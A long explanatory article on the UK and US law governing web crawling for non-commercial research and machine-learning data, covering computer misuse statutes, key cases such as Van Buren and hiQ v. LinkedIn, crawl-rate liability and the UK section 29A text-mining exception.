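# Web crawling for non-commercial research in the United Kingdom and the United States: the law and its effect on machine-learning data

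## What a web crawl does and which laws it meets

Web crawling is the automatic collection of web pages by a program called a crawler, which requests a page, stores it and follows its links to other pages. Scraping is the automatic extraction of chosen content, such as prices or posts, from web pages. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) traces both practices to the World Wide Web Wanderer, a program that researchers at MIT built in 1993 to measure the web's growth by following links. Search engines crawl to build their indexes, AI companies crawl to gather training data, and academics crawl for text and data mining (TDM), the use of computers to find patterns in large amounts of text or other data.

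Academics have had more reason to scrape data since platforms began closing their official data channels. In 2023 Twitter ended free research access, and comparable access would cost roughly $500,000 a year at its new prices. In 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts. Brown and colleagues expected more scraping to follow, including by people who had never scraped before.

Web crawling in the United Kingdom and the United States is subject to several older bodies of law, each with its own purpose, claimants and defences. Neither country has a statute specifically on crawling.

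### The steps, and who copies what

Suppose a university group crawls 300 news sites to study how newspapers write about migration. Its crawler sends a request to each site's server, which sends back a page. The group has accessed someone else's computer before it stores anything, so the first relevant law is the one on unauthorised access. The site's operator may also post terms of service and use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages.

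The crawler then stores the page, which is when copyright becomes relevant. The group now has a copy of the article, its photograph and the readers' comments, which may have different owners. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a pop song, whose tune, lyrics, recording and performance can each belong to a different owner. UK law treats storage as copying under section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA). In the US, storage falls under the copyright owner's exclusive right to reproduce the work.

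Many groups download an existing crawl instead of running their own. Common Crawl, a non-profit, hosts copies of more than 250 billion pages. The LAION datasets, which developers have used to train image models, contain captions and links but no images. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a study of generative AI training that the U.S. Copyright Office released in pre-publication form in May 2025, cites an account by LAION's makers of downloading the images and then discarding them. Anyone who wants to use the datasets has to download the images again. In the Office's view, deleting a copy afterwards does not undo any infringement, because the infringement would have occurred when the copy was made.

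The group uses software to extract the article text from raw pages, strip out menus, "read more" prompts and like counters, remove duplicates and poor-quality pages, and merge what is left with other collections. Most of these steps write a new version to disk. The US Copyright Office counts moving files between storage media, converting formats and building filtered subsets as further acts of copying, and says some edits may also involve the separate right to prepare derivative works. Removing an author's name during cleaning may also breach a US ban on removing copyright information.

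Compressing a work makes little difference to whether the result is a copy. The UK government gives the example of a drawing of a cartoon mouse. However small the compressed file, it is still a copy as long as it keeps the drawing's creative choices. Nobody has settled whether the most abstract encodings used in training still keep such choices. If a site is itself a database that took heavy investment to assemble, extracting a substantial part of it also falls under the UK's database right, which is separate from copyright.

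The next step is to analyse the stored text. Counting words requires loading it into memory. Training a model requires copying the whole training corpus, the collection on which the model learns, to fast storage and feeding it through in batches. During training, software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Lawyers disagree over whether the brief copies in memory count as copies in law. US law requires a copy to last for more than a "transitory duration". One appeal court held that software loaded into memory long enough for a technician to diagnose a fault was a copy, and another held that a video stream held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds was not. The question hardly matters for most projects, because the group has already made lasting copies. In the UK, developers have cited section 28A of the CDPA, on temporary copies, and section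 29A, the exception for computational analysis in non-commercial research.

Sharing the dataset is a separate act from collecting it, and everyone who downloads it makes another copy and needs their own legal justification. In the UK, the group may infringe copyright by communicating the works to the public, even if it built the dataset abroad. Publishing only links reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a court may ask whether the links opened the works to a "new public" that could not otherwise have reached them.

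Finally, the group may release the trained model. Someone who downloads its weights copies a newspaper article only if the weights contain that article. One study cited by the Copyright Office found that GPT-J, an openly available language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training corpus, the Pile, which holds over 200 million documents. Google, however, told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data. The Office concludes that copying weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from a work.

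An English High Court judge reached a comparable position in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), a picture agency's claim over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Adde explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026) that the judge accepted that weights could be an "article" under the UK rules on importing and distributing infringing copies. But the judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because, on the evidence, they had never contained a copy.

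### Six layers of law

| Layer | Where a crawl meets it | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to computers | Requesting pages | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Copyright | Storing, cleaning, training and sharing; releasing a model whose weights contain copies | CDPA, with the section 29A exception | Copyright Act, with the fair use defence |
| Database right | Extracting or sharing a substantial part of a database | Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997 | No equivalent right |
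| Contract | Any step that binding terms restrict | Contract law, subject to the contract override rule | State contract law, subject to preemption |
| Technical barriers | Getting past a technological protection measure | CDPA, section 296ZA and related sections | Copyright Act, section 1201 |
| Personal data | Any step that handles information about identifiable people | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Patchwork of state and federal privacy rules |

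The table uses three legal terms. The contract override rule makes a contract term unenforceable where it forbids something a copyright exception allows. Preemption is a US doctrine under which federal copyright law displaces certain state-law claims, including some contract claims. A technological protection measure is a barrier to access or copying that the law forbids circumventing.

A researcher has to clear each row separately. The guidance site CopyrightUser, in *Data scraping or mining and protected databases*, warns UK readers that when a copyright exception applies, they must still consider every other form of protection. In *The Law of Data Scraping*, Burrow (2021) criticises the 2014 reform that introduced section 29A because Parliament dealt only with copyright, one part of what she calls a patchwork, and left users with a confusing set of overlapping protections.

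A website's terms can restrict scraping even when neither copyright nor database right protects its data, as the airline Ryanair's dispute with PR Aviation shows. PR Aviation, a price-comparison business, had scraped flight data from Ryanair's website. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the EU directive on databases did not apply to such unprotected data, so nothing in the directive stopped Ryanair from restricting scraping by contract. Some exceptions to copyright and database right override contrary contract terms, but only where one of those rights applies. CopyrightUser concludes that contract can therefore be more effective at protecting data these rights don't cover than data they do.

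### Facts, expression and permission

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts themselves. A journalist who reads a rival's story may report the same events in her own words. To win an infringement case in the US, a plaintiff must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The Supreme Court set this test in 1991 in *Feist*, a case about telephone listings.

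It would seem to follow that a project interested only in facts has nothing to fear from copyright. The trouble is mechanical. A human reader can take a date from an article and leave the sentences behind, but a crawler ordinarily stores the sentences in order to find the date. A paper that publishes nothing except a table of word counts may rest on a million copied articles. (Some of what a crawler picks up also has protection that does not depend on originality: UK copyright in sound recordings, films and broadcasts covers the particular recording, however dull.)

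So most crawling research depends on an exception or defence that excuses copying that would otherwise infringe. In the UK, section 29A excuses copying for research that meets fixed conditions, while in the US, fair use can excuse it after a court weighs four factors. Both are narrower than ownership or a general licence because they cover only particular acts for particular purposes. For example, a group that shares a dataset it could lawfully make only for its own analysis needs another legal basis for the extra copies.

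The U.S. Copyright Office points out that "publicly available" is not a synonym for "authorized". Developers use the phrase for anything they can download without a password. The Pile, for example, includes text from Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse under an open licence that requires attribution. It also included Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Both were on the open internet. An ordinary news site falls between the two, because the publisher has put its articles up for people to read but has usually not given anyone permission to keep a copy of the archive.

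Public access matters mainly to whether a researcher may fetch a page. US courts have found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, does not apply to scraping a site that is open to everyone without an account. These rulings do not settle whether she may keep a copy of the page.

A contract binds only the people who made it, whereas a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies. A website that relies on its terms of service must therefore first show that the researcher agreed to them. This is easier with clickwrap, where the user clicks to accept the terms, than with browsewrap, where the site merely posts them. Brown and colleagues note that under US law the website must generally also prove a breach and resulting damage.

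Someone who downloads pages from Common Crawl has usually made no agreement with the sites that first published them, although the copyright in those pages still matters. On a social network, users commonly keep the copyright in their posts and give the platform a licence, so a scraper may face a contract claim only from the platform and a copyright claim only from the person who wrote the post.

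### Which country's law applies

Copyright law applies according to where the copying happens, regardless of the researcher's nationality or where the website is based. If a group in Leeds crawls a Californian site and saves the pages in Leeds, UK law governs those copies, while US law governs any copies its partners make by downloading the same files in Boston. A joint project can therefore be lawful in one country and infringing in the other, and if the team uses a cloud server, the copying may happen in a third country.

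The place of training was central to *Getty*. Stable Diffusion was trained in the US, and SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) records that Getty dropped its training and database right claims during the proceedings. The UK courts have therefore never decided whether training a model on unlicensed works infringes copyright. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can avoid UK copyright law by training abroad. That seems right for the training itself, but a model that contains copies can still be an infringing article once somebody imports it. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their foundation models outside the country, usually in the US. Small developers and individuals may find it harder to do so.

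Data protection law has separate rules on territory, so moving a server abroad may change the copyright position without changing the data protection position. Clearview AI, an American company that collected social media photographs to build a facial recognition system for police, is contesting how far the GDPR reaches. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, announced the hearing of that dispute in October 2026.

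### How much a ruling is worth

Statutes bind every court in both countries, but few of them mention crawling, so the law depends largely on how judges have applied the statutes' general wording to it. In England and Wales, a Supreme Court decision binds all the courts below, and a Court of Appeal decision binds the High Court. A High Court decision such as *Getty* binds only lower courts; other High Court judges will normally follow it but need not. Getty took the point about weights to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, so the High Court's ruling on that point could still be overturned.

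UK courts still follow rulings that the EU's Court of Justice gave before the end of 2020, including *Ryanair*, unless the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court departs from them. Newer judgments from EU countries, such as a Munich court's finding that OpenAI infringed copyright in song lyrics, can persuade UK judges but do not bind them.

The American system is more fragmented. Rulings by the federal trial courts, called district courts, do not bind other judges. The regional courts of appeals above them bind the district courts in their own region, called a circuit, but not those elsewhere. Only the Supreme Court binds the whole country. Contract law is state law, so a federal judge applying it sometimes has to predict how that state's highest court would rule.

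Much of the US law on scraping comes from district courts, the lowest level of the federal system. Brown and colleagues describe *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that scraped public profiles, as one of the few federal appellate decisions on scraping. Several of the rulings that researchers find most encouraging came from district courts. *Sandvig v. Barr* held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the anti-hacking statute, and *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* found no harm to the platform from a non-profit's scraping of public posts. A judge in New York or Michigan may find these rulings convincing but does not have to follow them.

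The stage a case has reached matters too. In *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, trial courts ruled on early motions to dismiss, at which a judge takes the claimant's allegations as true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The two rulings on whether model weights can infringe copyright look contradictory, but the allegations were different.

In an early appeal ruling on AI training, the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Westlaw, a legal database. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reported the September 2026 decision. District judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, which the Third Circuit covers, must now follow its reasoning, but how far that reasoning extends is unclear. The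 judges said explicitly that the case was not about generative AI, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expect litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

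## Fetching public pages: computer misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and the UK Computer Misuse Act of 1990 make it a crime to obtain data from someone else's computer without authorisation. Legislators wrote both Acts with hackers in mind, before the public web existed. A web server sends pages to anyone who requests them, so it is often hard to say when a request is unauthorised.

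### The UK offence

Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 17 defines access to include copying data or having it displayed, so requesting a web page counts as access. Prosecutors need not show that the defendant damaged anything, bypassed a password or meant any harm.

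Access is unauthorised when a person neither controls access of that kind nor has consent from someone who does. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, states that the defendant must have known that the access was unauthorised, and that recklessness is not enough. A researcher who honestly believed that a site allowed crawling has therefore not committed the offence, even if a court later decides that the site did not allow it.

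People rarely ask permission before reading a public website, so any consent has to be implied. The closest English ruling, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), concerns a teenager who flooded the email server of a company that had dismissed him. The High Court accepted that anyone who runs a mail server ordinarily consents to receiving email, much as a householder consents to visitors walking up the path. According to SCL's *Denial of Service Attacks*, the judges held that this consent did not cover messages sent in a quantity and at a speed likely to overwhelm the server.

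The judges thought, however, that a recipient might be taken to consent to emails that were merely unwanted if he had not configured his server to exclude them. Applied to the web, that reasoning suggests that the publisher of an open site might be taken to consent to a slow crawler, even if the publisher dislikes it. A researcher would have more difficulty relying on consent if the publisher had deliberately blocked the crawler.

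A publisher could try to withdraw consent by writing to the researcher, blocking the crawler's IP address or banning automated access in its terms. A letter is the strongest evidence that the researcher knew the publisher objected. Terms she never opened are weak evidence of what she knew. If she did read them, the publisher could argue that it had consented to display but not to bulk copying, because section 17 refers to consent to access "of the kind in question" and lists copying separately from display. The difficulty is that every browser copies a page in order to display it.

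Two older cases about insiders help show how clearly access must be refused. In *Allison*, an employee opened customer accounts without authority and passed the details to card forgers. The House of Lords held that this was unauthorised access, but the Crown Prosecution Service reads the case to mean that employees are guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of their authority. In *Bignell*, two police officers had an operator look up records on the police computer for private purposes, and the courts found no section 1 offence. By analogy, a vague line about "misuse" in a website's terms should not make crawling a crime.

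No reported UK judgment seems to apply section 1 to ordinary scraping of public pages, but a 2005 conviction in a London magistrates' court shows why researchers should not rely too heavily on that. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, had donated to a tsunami appeal through its website and began to worry that the site was fraudulent. He typed characters into the address bar that would have moved him up through the server's folders. Like a crawler, he had only sent a request to a public web server, and he took nothing and caused no damage. The court convicted him and fined him £400. The decision is not binding precedent, and Cuthbert was probing for a weakness, which a crawler following published links does not do.

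The Crown Prosecution Service also tells prosecutors deciding whether a case is worth bringing to consider the harm to the victim, whether the main purpose was financial gain, and how far the suspect went to disguise their identity. All of these factors weigh against prosecuting someone for running a university crawler that works slowly and gives a contact address. They weigh less strongly against prosecution if the crawler rotates through rented IP addresses while posing as an ordinary browser.

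### The promised research defence

Section 1 contains no defence for research. Ministers have promised one for security researchers, but not for researchers who crawl the web. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported that the security minister pledged in December 2025 to protect people who find and report security vulnerabilities. In February 2026, another minister told a parliamentary committee that the government had made "significant progress" on a limited defence to section 1, but he would not give a timetable, according to the debate published in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

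The government then put reform into its legislative programme in May. Sources briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems for vulnerabilities, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found one (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would also need to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold. Critics complained that this would shut out academics and hobbyists. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The CyberUp Campaign expected the proposal to be included in a forthcoming National Security Bill (*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*).

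Even a generous reform would do little for a social scientist who uses a crawler. The opposition's amendment in February would have required ministers to consider a defence for "ethical vulnerability research", defined as looking for weaknesses to cyber attack. A project that counts words in newspaper articles does not fit that definition, so it would still depend on implied consent.

### The CFAA and *Van Buren*

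The CFAA makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Unlike the UK Act, which creates only crimes, it also lets a website's owner sue, usually after showing at least $5,000 of loss within a year. This is why most American law on scraping comes from disputes between companies.

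Congress defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain". For years the federal appeal courts disagreed about whether this covered people who used valid access for a forbidden purpose. If it did, almost any breach of a website's terms could be a federal crime. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer*, a 2003 case about a travel company's public website, the First Circuit suggested that posting an explicit ban on scrapers could make scraping the site unauthorised.

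The Supreme Court settled most of that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid log-in, but police rules forbade him to use it for private purposes. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Both the facts and the outcome resemble those of *Bignell*.

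Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, described the test as "gates-up-or-down". A person breaks the law by entering a computer system, or an area of it such as a folder or database, that is off limits to them. If they are allowed to enter, their reason for doing so does not matter. Van Buren was entitled to see licence-plate records, so he did not break the law by looking them up. Barrett added that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

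In a footnote to the Court's opinion, Barrett left open whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether a contract or written policy can too. If only technical barriers count, ignoring a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. If contracts and policies also count, the First Circuit's suggestion about an explicit ban may still hold. That matters to the Leeds group's partners in Boston, which is in the First Circuit.

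### *hiQ v. LinkedIn*

hiQ Labs was a small San Francisco company that scraped LinkedIn profiles which users had made visible to everyone. It sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to leave. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop, invoked the CFAA, and said it had put technical measures in place to keep hiQ out. hiQ sued first. That August the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds the position until trial, which barred LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's access to public profiles.

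The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019. To win at that stage, hiQ had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favoured it and that its case raised serious questions. The judges accepted that hiQ would probably go out of business without the data. On the CFAA, they reasoned that "without authorization" implies a system for which people ordinarily need authorisation, such as one with a password, and that LinkedIn had no authorisation to revoke because anybody could read a public profile.

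LinkedIn asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In June 2021, shortly after *Van Buren*, the justices set the ruling aside and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit reached the same result with more confidence. The judges reasoned that, under the gates test, a public web page has no gate to raise or lower. They distinguished computers open to everyone from those that require permission, and thought that the "without authorization" provision applied only to the latter.

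In 2022, the Ninth Circuit decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA, which is less than a final ruling. The court said that a website might still have other claims, including copyright infringement, breach of contract or trespass. Researchers often overstate the decision by citing it as if it made scraping legal.

The district court lifted the injunction in August 2022, by which time hiQ had largely stopped doing business. In November it ruled on one of those claims, finding that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted as a LinkedIn customer. The breaches were scraping and using contractors who opened accounts under false identities to check hiQ's data. The judge left for trial hiQ's argument that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and tolerated it.

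The case settled before trial in December 2022. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, and agreed to destroy the data and the software it had built. It also accepted liability under the CFAA, including for using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. The settlement sets no precedent, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about public pages, from its earlier ruling for hiQ, still stands.

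### *Sandvig v. Barr*

The case closest to research practice began in 2016, when Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, joined other plaintiffs in challenging the CFAA as a restriction on free speech. Mislove and Wilson wanted to test whether job sites' algorithms rank candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create accounts for fictitious job seekers and employers, vary one characteristic at a time, and compare the results. This is the online form of the paired test, in which investigators send matched applicants to the same employer. The sites' terms banned false information, and the researchers feared prosecution.

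In March 2020 Judge John Bates, a district judge in Washington, held that the plan would not be a crime. In his view, a person accesses a website without authorisation by getting past a barrier that checks who is allowed in, such as a password requirement. Someone who opens an account in the ordinary way and then breaks the site's terms has not bypassed such a barrier. Bates worried that if breaking the terms were a crime, private companies would in effect be writing criminal law, because websites write long terms that few people read and change them at will.

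Because the judge read the statute this way, he did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protects this sort of testing, and he dismissed the case as moot. The researchers got a helpful opinion but no order protecting them. The sites could still close the researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

The risk of prosecution has fallen further since then. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a charging policy under which creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, in breach of their terms, is not enough by itself for a federal charge. That conduct closely matches the *Sandvig* plan. But the department can change the policy at any time, and the policy does not stop companies from suing.

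### Crawl rate and the burden on servers

A crawler can slow a website down even if it harms nobody's privacy and gets past no access barrier. American website owners have responded by suing for trespass to chattels, an old claim that covers interference with another person's movable property, including servers.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge ran a site that gathered listings from many online auctions. Its crawler requested pages from eBay about 100,000 times a day, around 1.5% of the requests eBay received. eBay objected and blocked the crawler's addresses, but Bidder's Edge continued through other addresses. A federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. He reasoned that if he allowed this crawler, other companies would send their own, and that together they might bring down eBay's site, though he did not find that this crawler was likely to do so alone.

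California's Supreme Court took a stricter view of the trespass claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff over nearly two years. Intel complained that its employees lost time reading and discussing them. The court found no trespass, by four votes to three, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor threatened to impair them. It interpreted *eBay* as a case about a threatened burden on the system.

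*Hamidi* is the better guide in California, where many of the large platforms are based. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), for example, a federal judge in California dismissed a trespass claim against a scraping company because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping impaired its servers. Other states may be more generous to websites. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit applied New York law and accepted the argument that one company's robots would encourage other companies to send theirs.

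A figure of 100,000 requests a day is little more than one a second, which eBay could handle even in 1999. A local newspaper on a cheap server may not be able to handle ten a second today, particularly if each request triggers a search of its archive. A crawler that waits ten seconds between requests fetches 8,640 pages a day from each site, so it needs about two months for an archive of half a million articles. At one request a second it would need about six days, but most academic projects can wait the two months.

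In the UK, a fast crawl can be a more serious crime than unauthorised access. Section 3 of the Act covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or hinder access to data, even temporarily, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, but recklessness about the impairment is enough. A researcher whose crawler accidentally takes a site offline is unlikely to have known that the act was unauthorised. If the owner emails to complain and she leaves the crawler running at the same speed, she may have both the knowledge and the recklessness required. *Lennon* was a prosecution under an earlier version of this section, and the limit that case set on implied consent applies naturally to a server overloaded by page requests.

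### Log-ins and blocks

American law protects scraping less when a page is behind a log-in. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), another Ninth Circuit case, concerned Power, a company that entered Facebook accounts with their users' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held that breaking the terms of use did not by itself make Power liable under the CFAA, but that continuing after the letter did. In *hiQ*, the same court distinguished *Power* because Facebook had protected the data with passwords.

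For a researcher with her own account, the legal position depends on whether the platform has revoked her access. If she logs in normally and collects posts she can see through it, *Van Buren* suggests that her access is authorized and that the platform has only a contract claim. If the platform has closed her account or told her in writing to stay out, *Power* suggests that further access is unauthorized, and borrowing a colleague's password would be reckless. The law on fake accounts is unsettled. Judge Bates thought that using them was not a crime, but hiQ conceded liability for them.

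A site owner suing under the CFAA must prove loss even if the scraper got past an access barrier. In *Ryanair v. Booking.com*, a Delaware jury found in 2024 that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by having others scrape fares from behind Ryanair's log-in. In January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not shown the required $5,000 of loss. An academic crawl would often cause less loss than that, although the owner's spending on investigating an intrusion can count towards the total.

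An IP block on a public page is a harder case. In 2013 a district judge in California held that Craigslist, the classified advertising site, could withdraw authorisation from a scraper called 3Taps by sending it a letter and blocking its addresses, even though everyone else could still read the listings. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *hiQ* points the other way, since LinkedIn had also sent a letter and used technical measures. That reasoning seems the better fit with *Van Buren*: a block on one visitor to a public page works more like a request to leave than like a lock, because the same person can read the page from a phone. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point, and outside the Ninth Circuit a researcher who changes address to escape a block is taking a real risk. (Getting round a barrier may also breach the separate law on technological protection measures.)

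Some pages need no password but have no links pointing to them. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a friend found that an AT&T web address returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the right serial number. The friend's program guessed serial numbers and collected about 114,000 email addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer of conspiring to breach the CFAA, but the Third Circuit threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court therefore did not settle whether guessing web addresses is unauthorised access, a question that does not arise for a crawler that only follows published links.

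The gates test does not apply in the UK, where section 1 depends on consent and does not require a barrier. A personal block or letter could therefore matter more in Leeds than in San Francisco, because it is evidence both that the owner has refused consent and that the researcher knows it. Switching to a new IP address to keep crawling would strengthen that evidence. The Leeds group cannot rely on *hiQ* even when it crawls an American site. Under sections 4 and 5 of the Act, the offence can apply if either the researcher or the target computer is in the relevant part of the UK, so a Boston partner crawling a British newspaper also has to consider it.

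In the UK, it is also a crime to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for unauthorised access, and this applies to researchers who publish their code. Prosecutors consider whether people widely use the tool for legitimate purposes. That test protects an ordinary crawler but not a script whose only function is to get past one platform's log-in.

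## Copying pages in the United Kingdom: the research exception

When the Leeds group's crawler saves a news article, the university makes a copy and needs either the owner's permission or an exception to copyright. Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* is the exception designed for this work. It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it so that they, or someone else with lawful access, can analyse it computationally. The analysis must be solely for non-commercial research, and the copy must carry a sufficient acknowledgement "unless this would be impossible for reasons of practicality or otherwise".

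If the copying meets these conditions, the researcher may copy whole works of any kind without asking or paying anyone. Unlike in the US, she does not have to show that the copying was fair. But the section tightly limits what she may do with the copies afterwards.

No UK court seems to have interpreted section 29A in a reported judgment since it came into force in June 2014. So anyone advising a researcher has to work from its wording, the official documents that accompanied it and rulings on neighbouring parts of the Act.

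### Why the government introduced it

The government set out its reasons in the Intellectual Property Office's *Exception for copying of works for use by text and data analytics* (2012), an impact assessment that it reissued with the legislation in 2014. Text mining software has to copy articles to extract facts, which copyright does not protect. Yet a university that had already paid for a journal needed further permission before its researchers could mine it. Officials thought that copyright had in effect given publishers an unintended right to control analytic technology.

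Their main example came from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. In a free online archive, it found 2,930 full-text articles published since 2000 with "malaria" in the title. Of these, 1,112 were free to read but not open access, so a researcher needed permission to mine them. They came from 187 journals. The Trust allowed an hour per journal to find the right person and ask, and estimated that this would take 187 hours and cost £3,999. For every article that mentioned malaria, the estimated cost was £18,630. An hour per journal may have been too little, since the British Library had spent 302 hours just identifying 299 rights holders.

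The assessment is much weaker on the national benefit. In one calculation, officials assumed that academics would read automated summaries, at five minutes each, instead of 204 full articles a year at 31 minutes each. For 144,000 academics, the time saved was worth more than £370 million a year. Few academics would stop reading papers, and officials conceded that they were counting the benefits of text mining as a whole, not those of the exception. In a more cautious estimate, they assumed that mining would save each academic 45 minutes a week, worth £123.5 million to £156.8 million a year in total. They entered zero for both costs and benefits in the cost-benefit table because nobody had supplied usable data, even on what publishers charged for mining licences.

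Even without those totals, the malaria example shows that asking permission becomes impractical at the scale where mining is most useful, because every additional owner adds to the time needed. The problem is greater on the web, where 300 news sites may carry work by thousands of photographers and freelance writers.

The government limited the exception to non-commercial research partly because EU law then left it little choice. The EU's 2001 copyright directive let member states create exceptions for scientific research only to the extent that a non-commercial purpose justified them. It also required users to name the source unless that was impossible, which explains the similar wording in section 29A. Another reason for the non-commercial limit was that it reduced publishers' losses, because they could still sell mining licences to companies. The exception did little for Mendeley, a software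 business quoted in the assessment, which was considering moving its text mining projects to the US because of uncertainty about British law.

### Lawful access to an open web page

The Act does not define "lawful access". The government's Intellectual Property Office equates it with already having "the right to read the work" in its public guidance, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), and warns that researchers will still have to buy subscriptions. Clearly, a university library has lawful access to a newspaper archive it subscribes to, and someone who gets in with a stolen password does not.

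An open news page falls between these cases because its readers have usually neither paid for it nor agreed to a licence. Some researchers fear that a court would read the lawful access condition narrowly and require the publisher's permission. A publisher could then stop researchers from relying on the exception by stating that only human readers may use the page. Researchers at CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, have raised a similar concern about the EU's exception for text and data mining, which is that if rights holders decide who has access, they may also end up deciding who can do machine learning.

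A wide reading seems more likely for pages that a publisher has deliberately opened to everyone. People can already browse such pages lawfully without a licence. In a 2014 dispute between British newspapers and the public relations industry, the EU's Court of Justice held that the copies a browser makes on screen and in its cache do not infringe copyright. The Intellectual Property Office's assessment also described the intended beneficiary as anyone with a right of access, "whether under a licence or otherwise and regardless of the conditions of access". The preamble to a 2019 EU directive likewise treats freely available online content as lawfully accessible, but the UK never adopted that directive, so it is at most persuasive.

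A passage in the assessment's summary helps the other side. It describes works that a publisher has already supplied to the user "separably from the publisher or provider's system", which sounds like files on a library's own disks rather than pages a crawler collects from a website. Neither passage would settle the matter in court. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court cited the rule that such background documents can help to show a provision's purpose but usually matter less than the words Parliament enacted.

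Rights holders argue that lawful access excludes pirated copies. They are probably right, because a pirate site cannot give anyone the right to read what it has taken. However, the Act requires lawful access to "the work", not to the particular copy, so a newspaper subscriber who downloads the same article from a pirate site might claim to qualify. Relying on that argument to build a corpus would be unwise. More commonly, a blog has reposted an article without permission and the crawler cannot tell. The researcher's ignorance of this is no defence to a claim for making the copy.

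Rights holders also say that the lawful-access condition excludes content licensed for another use. Suppose a picture agency lets a newspaper display a photograph, and the Leeds group copies it from the newspaper's site. The agency might object that it licensed the photograph for display, not data mining. But if lawful access meant permission to mine, the exception would cover only people who already had permission and so didn't need it. The rights holders' argument works better where a licence limits who may read the material. For example, a sociologist does not gain lawful access to a database that her university has licensed only for its medical students.

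### Whether training is computational analysis

The section covers computational analysis of "anything recorded in the work", which includes the pixels of a photograph and the timing of speech in a recording as well as text. Government guidance describes mining as a search for patterns, trends and other useful information. Counting words and grouping articles by topic clearly fit that description.

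Training a model also counts as analysis, at least in technical terms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes an expert witness in *Getty* who said that image generators of this type "learn the statistics of patterns" associated with the words in image captions. Measuring statistical patterns in a set of works is analysis in the ordinary sense.

The objection concerns generative models, which produce new text or images. Officials in 2012 had in mind software that would "establish new facts and relationships", and they assumed nobody would use the exception to develop substitutes for the original works. A model that writes news stories might produce such substitutes, while a classifier that sorts articles by topic does not.

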